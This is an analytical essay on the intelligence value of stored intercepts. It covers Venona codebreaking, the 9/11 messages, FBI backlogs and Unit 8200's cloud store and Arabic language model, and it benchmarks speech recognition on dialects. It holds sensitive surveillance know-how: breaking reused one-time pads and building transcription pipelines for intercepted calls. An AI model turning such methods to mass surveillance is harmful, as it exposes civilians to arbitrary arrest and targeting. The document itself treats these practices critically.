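Even a prompt and accurate report can fail to change what a government does. Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), a classic article on why intelligence failures are inevitable, blamed the major ones mainly on leaders' psychology rather than on analysts missing relevant data. Betts wrote that those in authority "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". He kept this view for decades. A CIA review of his later book quotes his judgment that failures happen "more often at the consuming than the producing end of intelligence", and that better analytic procedures would therefore bring only marginal improvement.

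Betts's notes on the October War of 1973, in which Egypt and Syria surprised Israel, show how a false alarm can weaken later warnings. Israeli commanders had thought an attack more likely in May than in October. When none came in May, David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility and could no longer persuade colleagues when his fears were justified. More intercepts might have helped Elazar, but he lacked credibility as well as evidence.

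Betts was equally doubtful about the usual remedies, because curing one fault tends to cause another. Before the October War, Israeli officials disregarded warning signs that contradicted the finished assessments. In the 1974 Cyprus crisis, American decision-makers made the opposite mistake by focusing on the latest raw data at the expense of refined analysis. A chat program that let ministers search raw intercepts themselves might keep them from disregarding such warning signs, but it might also lead them to neglect analysis as the Americans did.

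Leaders are also short of time. Betts recalled that even as a low-level member of the National Security Council staff, he never managed to read all the analyses relevant to his work. AI can summarize such analyses, but a summary does not make an unwelcome conclusion more believable.

Linda Weissgold, a former CIA deputy director for analysis, doubted in Newsday that a president would ever accept intelligence officers saying "the black box just told me so", because presidents want human insight and experience behind the options they consider. The Cipher Brief offers some evidence against this, reporting that some AI-generated products already go to senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. It also says that AI combined targeting data during a 38-day American air campaign against Iran that struck roughly 13,000 targets. But commanders choosing targets have already decided to fight,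 while Weissgold's doubt concerns earlier and more political choices.

The strength of her objection also depends on what the model finds. If it picks out one call from 2012 in which a foreign official takes a bribe, a linguist can check the recording and the president can read the translation, so nobody has to trust the model. If it infers a secret alliance from 40,000 fragments of conversation, no single recording proves the claim, and a skeptical president has good reason to ask how anyone knows the alliance exists.

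Faster reading would not overcome leaders' disbelief, which is the hardest of these problems for AI to solve. But disbelief matters most for warnings of war, Betts's main subject, and much of what a stockpile might contain could be useful without a president's approval. If a security service learned from old calls that one of its officers was meeting a foreign diplomat, it could cut off the officer's access to secrets the same day. Expelling the diplomat would probably still require a minister to believe the evidence.

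## What stored intercepts have yielded in practice

From 1943 until 1980, American codebreakers worked on one fixed collection of Soviet telegrams in a project called Venona. Because the government later published the results, Venona is the best public test of whether old intercepts stay useful. The evidence is patchier for three later cases: two messages that the NSA translated too late in September 2001, recordings that the FBI never had time to hear, and an Israeli store of Palestinian phone calls.

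### Venona and the reused pads

From 1939 the US Army collected encrypted telegrams between Moscow and its missions abroad, but nobody studied them for more than three years. According to NSA's *Venona Story*, Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher weeks earlier, started the work on February 1, 1943, at Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking center in Virginia. The codebreakers first sorted the thousands of telegrams by mission and by type of cipher, and eventually worked out that the senders were Soviet trade officials, diplomats and three intelligence services: the KGB, the army's GRU and naval intelligence.

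A KGB clerk encrypted a telegram by replacing each word or phrase with a number from a codebook, then adding a second number from a page of random digits called a one-time pad. The recipient had a copy of the same page and subtracted the second number. If nobody uses a page twice, an eavesdropper cannot break the cipher, because every possible message fits the digits equally well. But the Soviet plant that made the pads apparently reused some pages.

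An invented example shows why duplicating pages was a mistake. Say the codebook number for "agent" is 3847 and the number for "ship" is 1205, and two clerks with duplicate pages both add the random number 5926. They add digit by digit without carrying, so they send 8763 and 6121. An eavesdropper who subtracts one from the other in the same way gets 2642, which is also the difference between 3847 and 1205, because the random number cancels out. One difference reveals very little, but with hundreds of them codebreakers can guess at common words, test each guess against both telegrams and slowly recover the page. They still have to work out what the codebook numbers mean.

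Richard Hallock found the weakness in the trade telegrams in the fall of 1943, and Cecil Phillips and two colleagues broke into the KGB's cipher a year later. Almost two more years passed before Meredith Gardner, a linguist, could read parts of any KGB telegram. In December 1946, Gardner read a 1944 telegram that listed the leading scientists on the Manhattan Project.

How much the codebreakers could read depended on how many pages the Soviet plant had duplicated, so the share varied enormously by year and office:

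| KGB telegrams to Moscow | Share that codebreakers could read |
|---|---|
| New York, 1939–1941 | none |
| New York, 1942 | 1.8 percent |
| New York, 1943 | 15 percent |
| New York, 1944 | 49 percent |
| Washington, 1945 | 1.5 percent |

The codebreakers also read about half of the naval intelligence telegrams between Washington and Moscow from 1943, but none from any other year. Extra staff would not have helped with passages that Soviet clerks had encrypted properly, which the NSA calls "unrecoverable". Altogether, they produced about 3,000 translations, many with gaps. *Venona*, a history by the CIA and NSA, describes these as portions of more than 2,900 telegrams from 1940 to 1948.

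### Finding the people behind the cover names

Even a readable telegram seldom named a spy, because the KGB used cover names. The FBI had to match them to people by searching its files and making inquiries. In 1947, Gardner found an agent called ANTENNA, later renamed LIBERAL. One telegram gave the first name of LIBERAL's wife as Ethel. The FBI identified the couple as Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1950, about six years after the KGB sent the telegrams. It had identified Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to Moscow, in the summer of 1949.

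Donald Maclean, a British diplomat in Washington, took longer to find because KGB clerks referred to him inconsistently. Gardner began to break telegrams about Maclean in 1947 or 1948, but they came from both New York and Washington and used the names GOMER, GOMMER, "G." and "Material G". At first nobody realized that these all referred to one person. A language model comparing all the decrypted texts might have suggested the connection much sooner, although codebreakers would still have had to decrypt them.

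The NSA's list of major agents exposed between 1948 and 1951 also includes Harry Gold, David Greenglass, Theodore Hall, William Perl, Guy Burgess, Kim Philby and Harry Dexter White. Many more were never identified. Several hundred people in the United States appear in the telegrams as contacts or assets of Soviet intelligence. Most of the unidentified cover names in the New York traffic occur three times or fewer, which left investigators little to work with. One unidentified person, with the cover name PERS, was an important source on the atomic bomb.

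The FBI could still act on identifications made four to six years late, because spies often stay active for many years. *VENONA An Overview*, an article written inside the NSA, credits the project with stopping numerous spies, who were arrested or fled as the FBI closed in. But the identifications could not undo what those spies had already done. In April 1945 Moscow told its New York office that Fuchs's information on the bomb was "of great value", and by the time the FBI identified him, the Soviet Union was about to test its own bomb.

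The telegrams also helped investigators decide whom to believe. Elizabeth Bentley, a KGB courier, had given the FBI a 100-page statement about Soviet espionage in 1945. It was full of names, but she had no documents to support it, and many people discounted it. The telegrams confirmed most of what she had told the FBI. An old intercept can therefore be useful even if it contains no new name.

Other telegrams were out of date before anyone could read them. In December 1943 the KGB's Mexico City office sent Moscow its plans to free Leon Trotsky's murderer from prison by force. The Americans could not read any KGB telegram until 1946, too late to warn the prison, though the operation failed anyway.

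### What Moscow could do once it knew

The Soviet Union learned about Venona early, from at least two of its spies. Bentley told the FBI that the KGB had picked up limited information about the American effort in 1944. Bill Weisband, a native Russian speaker who had reportedly been a KGB agent since 1934, worked in Arlington Hall's Russian section from 1945 until his arrest in 1950. Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer, regularly received summaries of the translations as part of his official duties in Washington from 1949 to 1951. CIA officials received no formal briefing on Venona until 1953.

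But as NSA observes, Moscow could not get the telegrams back. Most of the successful work on the New York telegrams was done between 1947 and 1952, while Weisband and Philby could report on it. This is good evidence for one part of the stockpile argument, that people cannot go back and protect their old messages from a better reader.

Moscow could still protect some of the people the telegrams might expose. Maclean fled to the Soviet Union in 1951, before the British could question him. Weisband also did "very grave damage" to American interception of Soviet communications in general, since a government that learns its ciphers are weak can change them for new messages. Secrecy therefore mattered for intelligence from both stored and new messages, but intelligence from new messages was much easier to lose.

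### Thirty-seven years on the same telegrams

Some of the delay came because analysts did not recognize what they already had in their files. In the last days of the war in Europe, an American team found a photocopy of a half-burned KGB codebook in a castle in Saxony. KGB clerks had used that book for the telegrams of 1942 and 1943, but nobody knew this until at least eight years after the find, when the mathematician Samuel Chew made a new breakthrough in 1953 or 1954.

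Analysts issued hundreds of first-time translations between 1960 and 1980. The FBI, the CIA and the British asked the NSA to continue because they were still following up leads. In the final two years or so, the small remaining group produced 39 new translations, some of them significant, mainly for research into past espionage. In January 1980 Bill Kulp, who headed the unit, recommended that it close on schedule because the material was old, investigators had trouble making inquiries and finding other records to compare it with, and analysts had already exhausted the most important telegrams.

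Venona probably gives too hopeful a picture of what an ordinary backlog would yield. The work was slow because the messages were encrypted, not because there were too few people to read them, and the KGB had already selected the material by encrypting only what its officers thought worth telling Moscow. A few thousand such telegrams mentioned hundreds of agents and contacts, while the same number of random phone calls would probably mention none. Venona is also famous because it succeeded, and an agency that searched an old archive and found nothing would have no reason to publish a history of it.

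### The messages of September 10, 2001

On September 10, 2001, the NSA intercepted two messages in Arabic that it did not translate until September 12, the day after the 9/11 attacks. Pincus and Priest reported the wording in *NSA Sent a Warning on Eve of 9/11* as "The match is about to begin" and "Tomorrow is zero hour", citing unnamed senior intelligence officials. Dawn's *US heard tomorrow is zero hour on Sept 10*, also relying on anonymous sources, gave the first message as "the match begins tomorrow", a more definite warning. Outsiders cannot check which translation is closer to the Arabic.

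*US intercepted al-Qa'ida warning on 10 September* (Buncombe, 2002) reports that the speakers were associates of Al Qaeda in Afghanistan and Saudi Arabia. The NSA had ranked the messages "high priority" but not "top priority", so other material came first. A two-day delay was not especially slow by the standards of the time. FBI policy required linguists to review Al Qaeda wiretaps within 12 hours, but the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that 36 percent of the sessions that field offices forwarded to headquarters for translation in April 2004, well after the attacks, took longer than that just to arrive.

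If a machine had translated both messages within a minute, officials would have had less than a day's warning that something was going to happen, and they would not have known what or where. The House and Senate intelligence committees investigated the attacks together. Their Joint Inquiry's *Final Report* (2002) concluded that the agencies had collected a great deal of valuable intelligence on Osama bin Laden, but that none of it identified the time, place and specific nature of the attacks.

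James Bamford, an NSA historian quoted by The News, wrote that officials would later stress how little the messages revealed about where, when or what. Officials had also heard this kind of talk before. The News counted at least 33 communications between May and July that suggested an attack might be imminent, or about five every two weeks. Officials could not close airports or evacuate buildings after each one, and two more vague messages would have given them little reason to do so on September 10.

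The News argued that the earlier warnings made the NSA's slowness more startling, since these messages came from suspected Al Qaeda locations. That is a fair criticism of the agency's priorities, but faster translation would not necessarily have stopped the hijackers. A better argument for prompt reading is the Joint Inquiry's other conclusion, that the agencies held information that was clearly relevant when considered together. The two messages might have added urgency to other evidence, such as reports about particular suspects already in the United States.

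After the attacks, the messages were too late to serve as a warning, but they became more useful as possible leads to the people responsible. On September 10 the speakers were among many people who talked about an attack. By September 12 investigators had reason to think that these speakers had known the date, which made their names, contacts and earlier calls far more important.

### What the FBI left unheard

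The FBI's unreviewed wiretaps are a better guide to an ordinary backlog, because people had run out of time to listen. The inspector general's first audit, dated July 2004 and excerpted in Middle East Quarterly, counted more than 119,000 unreviewed hours in languages associated with counterterrorism and 370,000 in languages associated with counterintelligence. By the 2009 audit, whose totals Privacy SOS reported, the counterterrorism backlog seems to have shrunk by more than half and the counterintelligence backlog to have roughly tripled. The comparison is not exact, because the first audit sorted recordings by language. The inspector general warned in 2009 that leaving such material unreviewed raised the risk that the FBI would miss important information it already had, according to Benton's *FBI Slow to Review Intercepted Communications*.

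The FBI mainly replied that much of the backlog contained nothing to hear and that its linguists had heard what mattered most. On the first point, it told the auditors in 2005 that 52.8 percent of one set of 8,354 hours of counterterrorism audio was probably white noise, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. That would leave a little under 4,000 hours. On the second, it quoted the auditors' finding that none of the counterterrorism backlog in March 2005 was in its highest-priority cases.

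After the 2009 audit, the Department of Justice told Congress that the counterterrorism backlog was just over 0.5 percent of the counterterrorism audio collected since August 2002. That figure seems to rely on the FBI's count of the backlog. The auditors' count was ten times higher, which would make the share about 5 percent. The department also defended leaving millions of electronic files unopened, saying that automated tools had identified which ones linguists should review.

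The published figures count hours of audio, so they don't show how valuable the unheard conversations were. But most of the unheard audio concerned foreign spies, and Venona suggests that such material is the most likely to be useful years later, even if linguists had already picked out the most promising recordings.

The recordings' age is a disadvantage, however. Any that survive from 2005 are now 21 years old. Most of Venona's arrests came within about six years of the telegrams, and investigators today would face some of Kulp's problems in finding witnesses and records.

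### Israel's store of Palestinian calls

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's equivalent of the NSA, used to keep the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it regarded as suspects. Yossi Sariel, who commanded the unit from 2021 to 2024, wanted to record far more people. Many of the Palestinians who carried out a wave of stabbings in 2015 were teenagers unknown to the security services. Like the analysts who used SOMALGET in the Bahamas, he wanted recordings of people nobody yet had a reason to target.

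+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that an Israeli intelligence unit had moved recordings of millions of Gaza and West Bank calls to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. Several sources said the aim was to store "a million calls an hour".

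The size of Unit 8200's store of intercepts is uncertain. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, which reporters equated to about 200 million hours of audio. Straight Arrow News' *'A million calls an hour'* described this as 200 million hours of captured phone calls, but dozens of Israeli army units used Microsoft's cloud, and it is not publicly known how much of the data was Unit 8200's.

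The unit reportedly kept calls for about a month, and longer when it needed to. Even a million three-minute calls an hour would produce only 36 million hours of audio a month. Unless calls were much longer, either most of the 11,500 terabytes was not call audio or the unit kept many recordings for more than a month. The New Arab's *Israel stored mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's European servers* (2025) described the main advantage, which was that officers could listen to a person's earlier calls once that person became a target.

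Three Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that over the previous two years the army had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and that it often based arrests in the West Bank on them. Several sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. One officer said it was reassuring to know that the system would pick up someone saying "I want to become a martyr". The sources gave no count of attacks prevented, and people who worked on a project may overrate it.

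Another officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, the store was "where they find the excuse". Straight Arrow News reported that officers also searched it for justification after strikes. According to Reason's *'Tracking Everyone, All the Time'*, governments build such systems in response to a threat and then discover how useful the data is for other purposes.

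A store of this kind can make almost anyone look guilty. If one innocent call in a thousand contains a joke, an angry remark or an ambiguous phrase that sounds incriminating, and a person makes ten calls a day, the chance of at least one such call is about 26 percent in a month and 97 percent in a year. Anyone who wants to make an arrest and searches a year of calls will almost always find something. One officer said that almost no one in the territories was "clean" any longer. This also makes the store less useful for intelligence, because a suspicious phrase that turns up in nearly everyone's calls does not help distinguish attackers from other people.

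Unit 8200 also failed to foresee Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) mentions critics who thought the unit had come to rely too much on technology, including transcription software in place of fluent Arabic speakers. But the attack is an imperfect test of the stored calls' value, because one intelligence officer said that enthusiasm for keeping Gaza's calls in the cloud increased only afterwards.

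### The denials and Microsoft's response

After the investigation appeared, the Israeli army's spokesperson denied its central claim, saying that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. Microsoft did not deny that Unit 8200 was a customer, but described the work as cybersecurity and said it had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians or the collection of their calls. It also disputed the role attributed to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying he attended only ten minutes of a 2021 meeting with Sariel.

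Seven weeks later Microsoft partly changed its position. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), its president, Brad Smith, told employees that a review had found evidence supporting elements of the reporting, including evidence about the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He announced that Microsoft had disabled specified storage and AI services because it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. This is hard to reconcile with the army's flat denial. But Microsoft had examined only its own business records, not the customer's files, so it confirmed that the storage existed without establishing what was in it.

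The cut-off probably did not destroy the recordings. Berger reported that Israeli military officials told local news outlets that the unit had backed up its data beforehand and that the army's operational capabilities were unharmed. The officials had an obvious reason to say this even if it was false. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final account of the affair, cited press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. Microsoft had not changed its findings, and it still supplied the ministry with Azure and AI services, including translation.

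Some people in the unit had been uneasy about keeping sensitive material abroad. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry had warned that foreign human rights laws might lead to orders restricting services to Israel. In the end, a private company restricted services without a court order. A state that rents storage for its stockpile can therefore lose access to it, or have to move it quickly, for reasons unrelated to the recordings' value.

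### How fast different kinds of information lose their value

A warning is useful only until the event it concerns. The messages of September 10 were worthless as warnings by the following afternoon, and the plan to free Trotsky's murderer had failed long before anyone could read it. Most information about where someone is or what they are about to do also goes out of date, including much of what an army needs to plan an airstrike. AI can help by reading new traffic faster, but it cannot make this kind of information useful again when it comes from a 2012 recording.

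Identities stay useful much longer. The KGB's telegrams of 1944 still led to spies in 1950, and the FBI, the CIA and the British were still pursuing leads from them in the late 1970s. An identity usually stops being useful when the person retires, dies, flees or loses access to secrets. This happens at different times for different people, so an archive of identities loses value gradually over decades, whereas a warning loses its value all at once.

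A record that two men knew each other in 2010 remains true even if both have since changed employers, and it may explain how one of them later obtained a contract or a visa. The Venona telegrams revealed many such connections, including who had recruited whom, who carried film for whom, and which agents had moved from the GRU to the KGB.

Habits and methods fall somewhere in between. The telegrams described how KGB officers arranged passwords, photographed documents and checked whether they were being followed. A service can change such procedures within months if it learns an opponent knows them, but otherwise may keep them for years because its officers have trained in them.

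These differences suggest that an agency with limited computing power and few linguists would do better to start with recordings that might concern people who still hold power or have access to secrets than to work through its stockpile in date order from either end. It should look for those people's identities and contacts rather than their plans. It should also preserve travel records, personnel files and case notes from the same years. Kulp's analysts could still translate Soviet telegrams after 35 years, but by then investigators often had too little other material to compare them with.

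## Transcribing and translating intercepted speech

Venona's analysts worked from text, but software has to transcribe a stored phone call, and usually translate it, before anyone can search it for the name of a person who still matters. Software now does this well for clear, formal speech in major languages and much less well for dialect on a bad line. Israel's Unit 8200 responded to that gap by training a language model partly on its own intercepts, so stockpiled intercepts can also help train the software that processes them.

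### From sound to translation

To transcribe the call between the brothers in France and Yemen, software first finds the stretches that contain speech and cuts them into pieces, since many recognizers accept only about 30 seconds at a time. Bad cuts can make the transcript much less accurate. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), a test on accented English, OpenAI's widely used recognizer Whisper got between 10.7 and 42.9 percent of the words wrong, depending on how the researchers divided the calls.

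The software then works out who is speaking. This is easy if the agency recorded each end of the line separately. If both voices share one track, the software must group stretches of speech by how the voice sounds, and a mistake attributes one speaker's words to the other. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that people often spot such swaps easily, but software cannot reliably identify them from the transcript alone.

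A speech recognizer also has to identify the language, because if it guesses wrong, it may write in the wrong alphabet. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling Meta's recognizer the language in advance reduced errors. The share of wrong characters fell from 11.8 to 7.9 percent on one collection of volunteers' recordings, but barely changed on Babel, which consists mainly of phone calls.

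The recognizer usually has two parts. An encoder turns the sound into numbers that describe its features, and a decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, choosing tokens that fit both the sound and the words already written. Using the earlier words helps when the audio is noisy, but it can also lead the decoder to write a fluent sentence that nobody said.

Finally, a language model translates the transcript. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models have matched or beaten specialized translation systems in recent rounds of WMT, the field's annual evaluation. For widely spoken languages, transcription now probably introduces more errors than translation.

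### What a low error rate can hide

Researchers usually score a transcript by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose a caller says these 20 words: "Tell Karim the driver is not coming on Thursday so he should leave the boxes at his uncle's house tonight." A machine writes "Karen" for "Karim", drops "not" and gets everything else right. Two errors in 20 words is a rate of 10 percent, which is good for a phone call. But an analyst who searches for Karim will not find the call, and one who finds it some other way will think the driver is coming on Thursday.

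Another machine drops "on", "so" and both uses of "the". It loses nothing that matters, but its error rate is 20 percent, twice as high.

Negation can be even easier to miss in Arabic. A Palestinian may say *ba'raf* for "I know" and *ba'rafish* for "I don't know", so one faint syllable at the end of a word reverses the meaning.

Speech recognition systems often get names wrong. *ContextASR-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used clear artificial speech full of names and technical terms. In English, Whisper had a word error rate of 9.4 percent but got 40 percent of the names and terms wrong. Names make up so few words that they hardly affect the overall score. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of English dictation, names were 183 of 10,776 words, so a system that did almost ten percentage points worse on names than on other words lost only about 0.2 points overall.

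Recognizers built around a large language model did better because they have learned more names. One of them, Kimi-Audio, missed 20 percent of the names and terms in the same test, but only 8 percent when Wang and colleagues gave it a list of the ones in the recording. Two other models, however, began repeating names from the list instead of transcribing the speech. An agency could supply a list of its targets in the same way, but a recognizer that made this error would add their names to transcripts of conversations in which nobody mentioned them.

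Small transcription errors can also become more serious when a language model works from the transcript. *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) added background noise to 272 acted medical consultations and had a language model write notes from Whisper's transcripts. Mild, steady noise raised the word error rate only from 16.54 to 17.25 percent, but the share of notes that a second model judged unsafe, using a reference that doctors had checked, doubled from 13.6 to 27.2 percent. In one transcript, "two hours" of pain became "two days". In another, a patient who had denied seeing a rash seemed to report one.

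Background voices caused much more trouble than steady noise. When they were loud, 92 percent of the notes were unsafe, partly because Whisper mixed the strangers' words into the conversation. Calls from cafés and crowded homes may well have the same problem. The researchers made the language model support each important claim with a quotation from the transcript and deleted any quotation that wasn't in it, which reduced the unsafe share to 71 percent. This check can catch claims the language model invented, but not Whisper's transcription errors.

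The text "the driver is coming" gives a translation system no sign that the transcription may be wrong, so the English translation will show no uncertainty either. Models that translate directly from audio may avoid this because they don't have to settle on a transcript first. They can also use tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out. Papi and colleagues compared six such models with 16 other systems, 12 of which transcribed the speech before translating it. Transcribing first was still the most reliable method overall, though the newest audio models matched or beat it under some conditions.

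The comparison covered only Chinese, English and a few other European languages. It tested only models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, so larger models might do better. A transcript also gives a linguist something to check against the recording. An agency could run both kinds of system and have a person review the calls on which they disagree.

### Phone lines, dialects and rare languages

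Governments have long paid for work on this problem. While the NSA was developing the keyword search described earlier, the Pentagon's DARPA funded BBN Technologies' *BBN/AUB DARPA Babylon Levantine Arabic Speech and Transcripts* (2005), a collection of 60.6 hours of the Arabic spoken in Lebanon, Jordan, Syria and Palestine. In *Development of a Conversational Telephone Speech Recognizer for Levantine Arabic* (2005), Vergyri, Kirchhoff and colleagues had to treat the dialect as a new task and adapt their existing system to it.

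IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, later ran two larger programs. In Babel, which began in 2012 and produced the phone calls that Meta used, teams had to build keyword search for languages such as Pashto and Zulu from a small amount of transcribed speech. MATERIAL, which began in 2017, aimed to let an analyst who knew only English search foreign speech and text and read a summary of the results. General-purpose models can now do much of this without a special program for each language, but their accuracy varies widely.

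Speech on ordinary phone lines is difficult to transcribe because the lines carry audio at 8,000 samples per second, which cannot represent frequencies above 4,000 hertz. Much of the difference between "s" and "f" is above that limit. *Responsible ASR* (Godambe, Choudhary et al., 2026) tested recognizers on real customer-service calls in Hindi. Whisper had a word error rate of 49 percent, and Google's service for telephone audio had a rate of 37 percent. Whisper did worse on customers, who often called from noisy places, than on agents in offices.

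For Arabic, Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues (2026), in *Sada-ASR*, compared 12 systems in October 2026, including one that their own company sells. These are some of the word error rates, in percent:

| Variety | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI | Jais-ASR (open-weight) | Sada-ASR (the company's own) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal Arabic | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Egyptian | 13 | 14 | 18 | 17 | 9 |
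| Omani | 20 | 22 | 23 | 23 | 16 |
| Syrian | 20 | 26 | 27 | 27 | 20 |
| Lebanese | 23 | 32 | 30 | 30 | 25 |

Every system did much worse on dialect than on formal Arabic. The clips averaged eight seconds, and long intercepted calls would probably be harder. But Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so some of these errors are just the right word spelled differently. Callers also mix English into their Arabic, and a recognizer can lose points for writing an English word in the wrong alphabet. When Khaled and colleagues left out clips with digits, number words or Latin letters, Sada-ASR's lead over Microsoft shrank from 1.83 points to 0.74. A linguist can easily read a transcript with these differences in spelling or alphabet, but a keyword search may miss the affected words.

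Other tests gave worse results. For *Almieyar*, Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues (2026) recorded new speech in 17 dialects so that no model could have been trained on it. The best system, an OpenAI model, got 35 percent of the words wrong but only about 17 percent of the characters, so many of the wrong words were nearly right.

*Arab Voices* (2026) covers Yemen. Its best model got 35 percent of the words wrong in the dialect of Sanaa and 29 percent in that of Taiz and Aden, so software would have correctly transcribed perhaps two-thirds of what the brothers said. In two Iraqi varieties, even the best model had an error rate above 70 percent. Another model's error rate reached 368 percent because it wrote several wrong words for each one spoken, and added words count as errors.

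Yet in *Almieyar*, OpenAI's model had an error rate of only 28 percent on recordings of people describing pictures in Iraqi and the related Ahwazi dialect. The two tests used different models and recordings, but a gap this large suggests that how and where people speak can matter as much as their dialect.

Speech recognition has improved the most for rare languages. The NSA's language software handles more than 90 languages, according to The Cipher Brief. Meta's freely downloadable system covers over 1,600, including more than 500 that no speech recognizer had supported before. Keren and colleagues found that Meta's system got at most 10 percent of characters wrong in 78 percent of the languages they scored, but in only 36 percent of those with less than ten hours of transcribed training speech. The share of words with errors would be considerably higher, because a single wrong character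 can make a whole word wrong.

Moderate background noise reduced accuracy only slightly, but the system still got about 19 percent of characters wrong on Babel's phone calls. A version for languages missing from its training data got 14 percent of characters wrong when given ten transcribed examples, compared with 26 percent for the best version without examples. An agency that suddenly needs to transcribe an obscure language could therefore get a rough transcript almost at once.

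Error rates also vary widely between languages, which the average doesn't show. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on spontaneous speech in 14 African languages. Gemini got 8 percent of the words wrong in Swahili and 73 percent in Fulani. The researchers' company sells a model trained on African speech, which got 35 percent wrong in Fulani and 24 percent on average, compared with Gemini's average of 32 percent.

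### How Unit 8200 built a language model

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Israeli army set up a team to find out what such models could do for intelligence. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, said in a 2024 lecture that the early hope was for AI agents to read all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes and predict who the next terrorist would be. The lecture got little attention until +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, an investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported it and confirmed the model's existence with three Israeli security sources.

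The team made little progress at first. OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model or to let the unit run it on an offline network, though the army later bought access to OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's cloud. Sayedoff also said that existing models could process only standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents. The unit wanted a model of the spoken dialects that Sayedoff said "hate us".

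After October 7, 2023, specialists from companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft joined the unit as reservists. Ori Goshen, a co-founder of the Israeli AI company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of its employees worked on the project during their reserve duty.

A source quoted in Arab News' *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like AI tool targeting Palestinians, says investigation* said that the Israeli military unit had to gather all the spoken Arabic it had ever held in written form in one place. The collection came to about 100 billion words, some of them from intercepted Palestinian conversations. Nobody has said publicly what share came from phone calls. If all of it did, it would amount to about 11 million hours of talk at 150 words a minute.

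Public collections are tiny by comparison. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Multi-Language Conversational Telephone Speech 2011* has 41 hours of Levantine phone calls. Its *Levantine Arabic QT Training Data Set 4 (Speech + Transcripts)* has 901 calls, but only 229 of the 1,802 speakers are Palestinian.

Calls with no intelligence value were still useful for training. One source told +972 Magazine that no analyst would care about someone phoning a friend to say they were waiting outside the school, "But for a model like this, it's gold". A language model must be trained on ordinary conversation before it can be used to detect anything unusual, and a backlog of dull calls provides good material for that training.

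A text model cannot learn from sound, so people or software had to transcribe the calls first. The unit already had smaller models that transcribed spoken Arabic and translated it into Hebrew. Outsiders do not know whether those models produced the training text. If they did, the large model may have learned some of their mistakes.

The smaller models had already let army commanders who knew no Arabic read the intercepts in Hebrew and choose people to arrest without going through the unit's language centers. This removed the linguists, who were the most likely to notice a bad translation. Several sources said that arrests had become much more frequent, and that a vague suspicion was often enough to detain someone without charge.

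Sayedoff's lecture and the three sources are good evidence that the project existed, but not that it worked. The model was still being trained in the second half of 2024, and +972 Magazine could not find out whether the army had begun using it. The army did not answer specific questions and said only that professionals oversee its use of technology "to ensure maximum accuracy".

### Is a stockpile of intercepts hard to replace?

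The Hindi study gives the best public indication of how much such data could help. Godambe and colleagues trained an encoder on 100,000 hours of untranscribed calls by hiding short stretches of sound and making it predict what was missing. They then trained the whole recognizer on just 50 hours of transcribed calls. Its word error rate was 19 percent, compared with 29 percent for a similar model trained on the 50 hours alone.

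To improve it further, they had two recognizers transcribe another 5,000 hours and kept the recordings where the two transcripts largely agreed. Adding those to the training data cut the error rate to 16.6 percent, about a third of Whisper's.

An intelligence agency could use the same method, training on untranscribed calls from its backlog and on recordings that linguists had already transcribed. Old intercepts that had already been examined could therefore be worth keeping for training even if they had no remaining intelligence value.

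But the study also suggests that much of the benefit doesn't require a large stockpile. Godambe and colleagues reduced a free Hindi recognizer's error rate from 44 to 23 percent by training it on the same 50 hours. That was more than four-fifths of the improvement they got with the 100,000 hours. For Indian English, the adapted free recognizer was very slightly better than the one built on the large collection. Keren and colleagues similarly reduced character errors in Central Kurdish from 15 to 6 percent with about nine hours of transcribed speech.

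A rival could record or buy a few dozen hours of speech in almost any language. Researchers without intercepts are also finding more training material on the internet. *GigaSpeech 3* (2026) and Khaled and colleagues both train Arabic speech recognizers on audio with unreliable labels, which is much easier to find than audio with accurate transcripts.

A large stockpile still offers things that are hard to buy, such as private conversations, local nicknames and the way members of one organization talk to each other. A rival could get those calls only by having intercepted them itself or by stealing them. It could instead steal the model trained on them, which would be far smaller than the stockpile and would contain much of what it learned in training.

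The size of this advantage also depends on whom each state wants to hear. A Chinese agency listening to American officials needs English, which has the most public training data, and an American agency listening to officials in Beijing mostly needs Mandarin, which also has plenty. The advantage is greatest for languages and dialects that people seldom write down or publish, so it probably matters more for Israel's surveillance of Palestinians than for the contest between the United States and China.

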